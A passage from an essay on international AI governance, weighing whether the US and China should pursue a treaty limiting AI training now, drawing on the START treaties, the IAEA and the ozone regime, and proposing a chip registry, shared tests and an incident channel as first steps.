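Rivals do reach narrow agreements. Washington and Moscow limited their largest nuclear weapons through the START treaties, which included inspections and required both sides to agree on decisions. Russia suspended the last of those treaties in 2023, and it has since expired. Having only two parties did not protect it once relations collapsed. The US–China incident channel is much more modest, and both governments agreed to it only a year after a trade war.

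Some people think governments should not seek a treaty now. A limit on training would give up economic benefits, experts disagree on how large the risks are, and the methods for checking compliance are unfinished. According to Chesterman, UN members who discussed AI institutions in 2024 did not want anything ambitious and had little money to offer. Chesterman also thinks major changes to international institutions usually follow a crisis.

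Those who want to start anyway can point to the order in which earlier regimes developed. The IAEA began work eleven years before states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the 1985 ozone convention committed its parties to little besides research, two years before the Montreal Protocol set limits. Governments could likewise build the chip registry, agree on common tests and use the incident channel before they settle any limit. None of these steps requires a treaty, and each would shorten a later negotiation. Delaying them until the inspection methods mature would waste the period in which only two governments have to agree.
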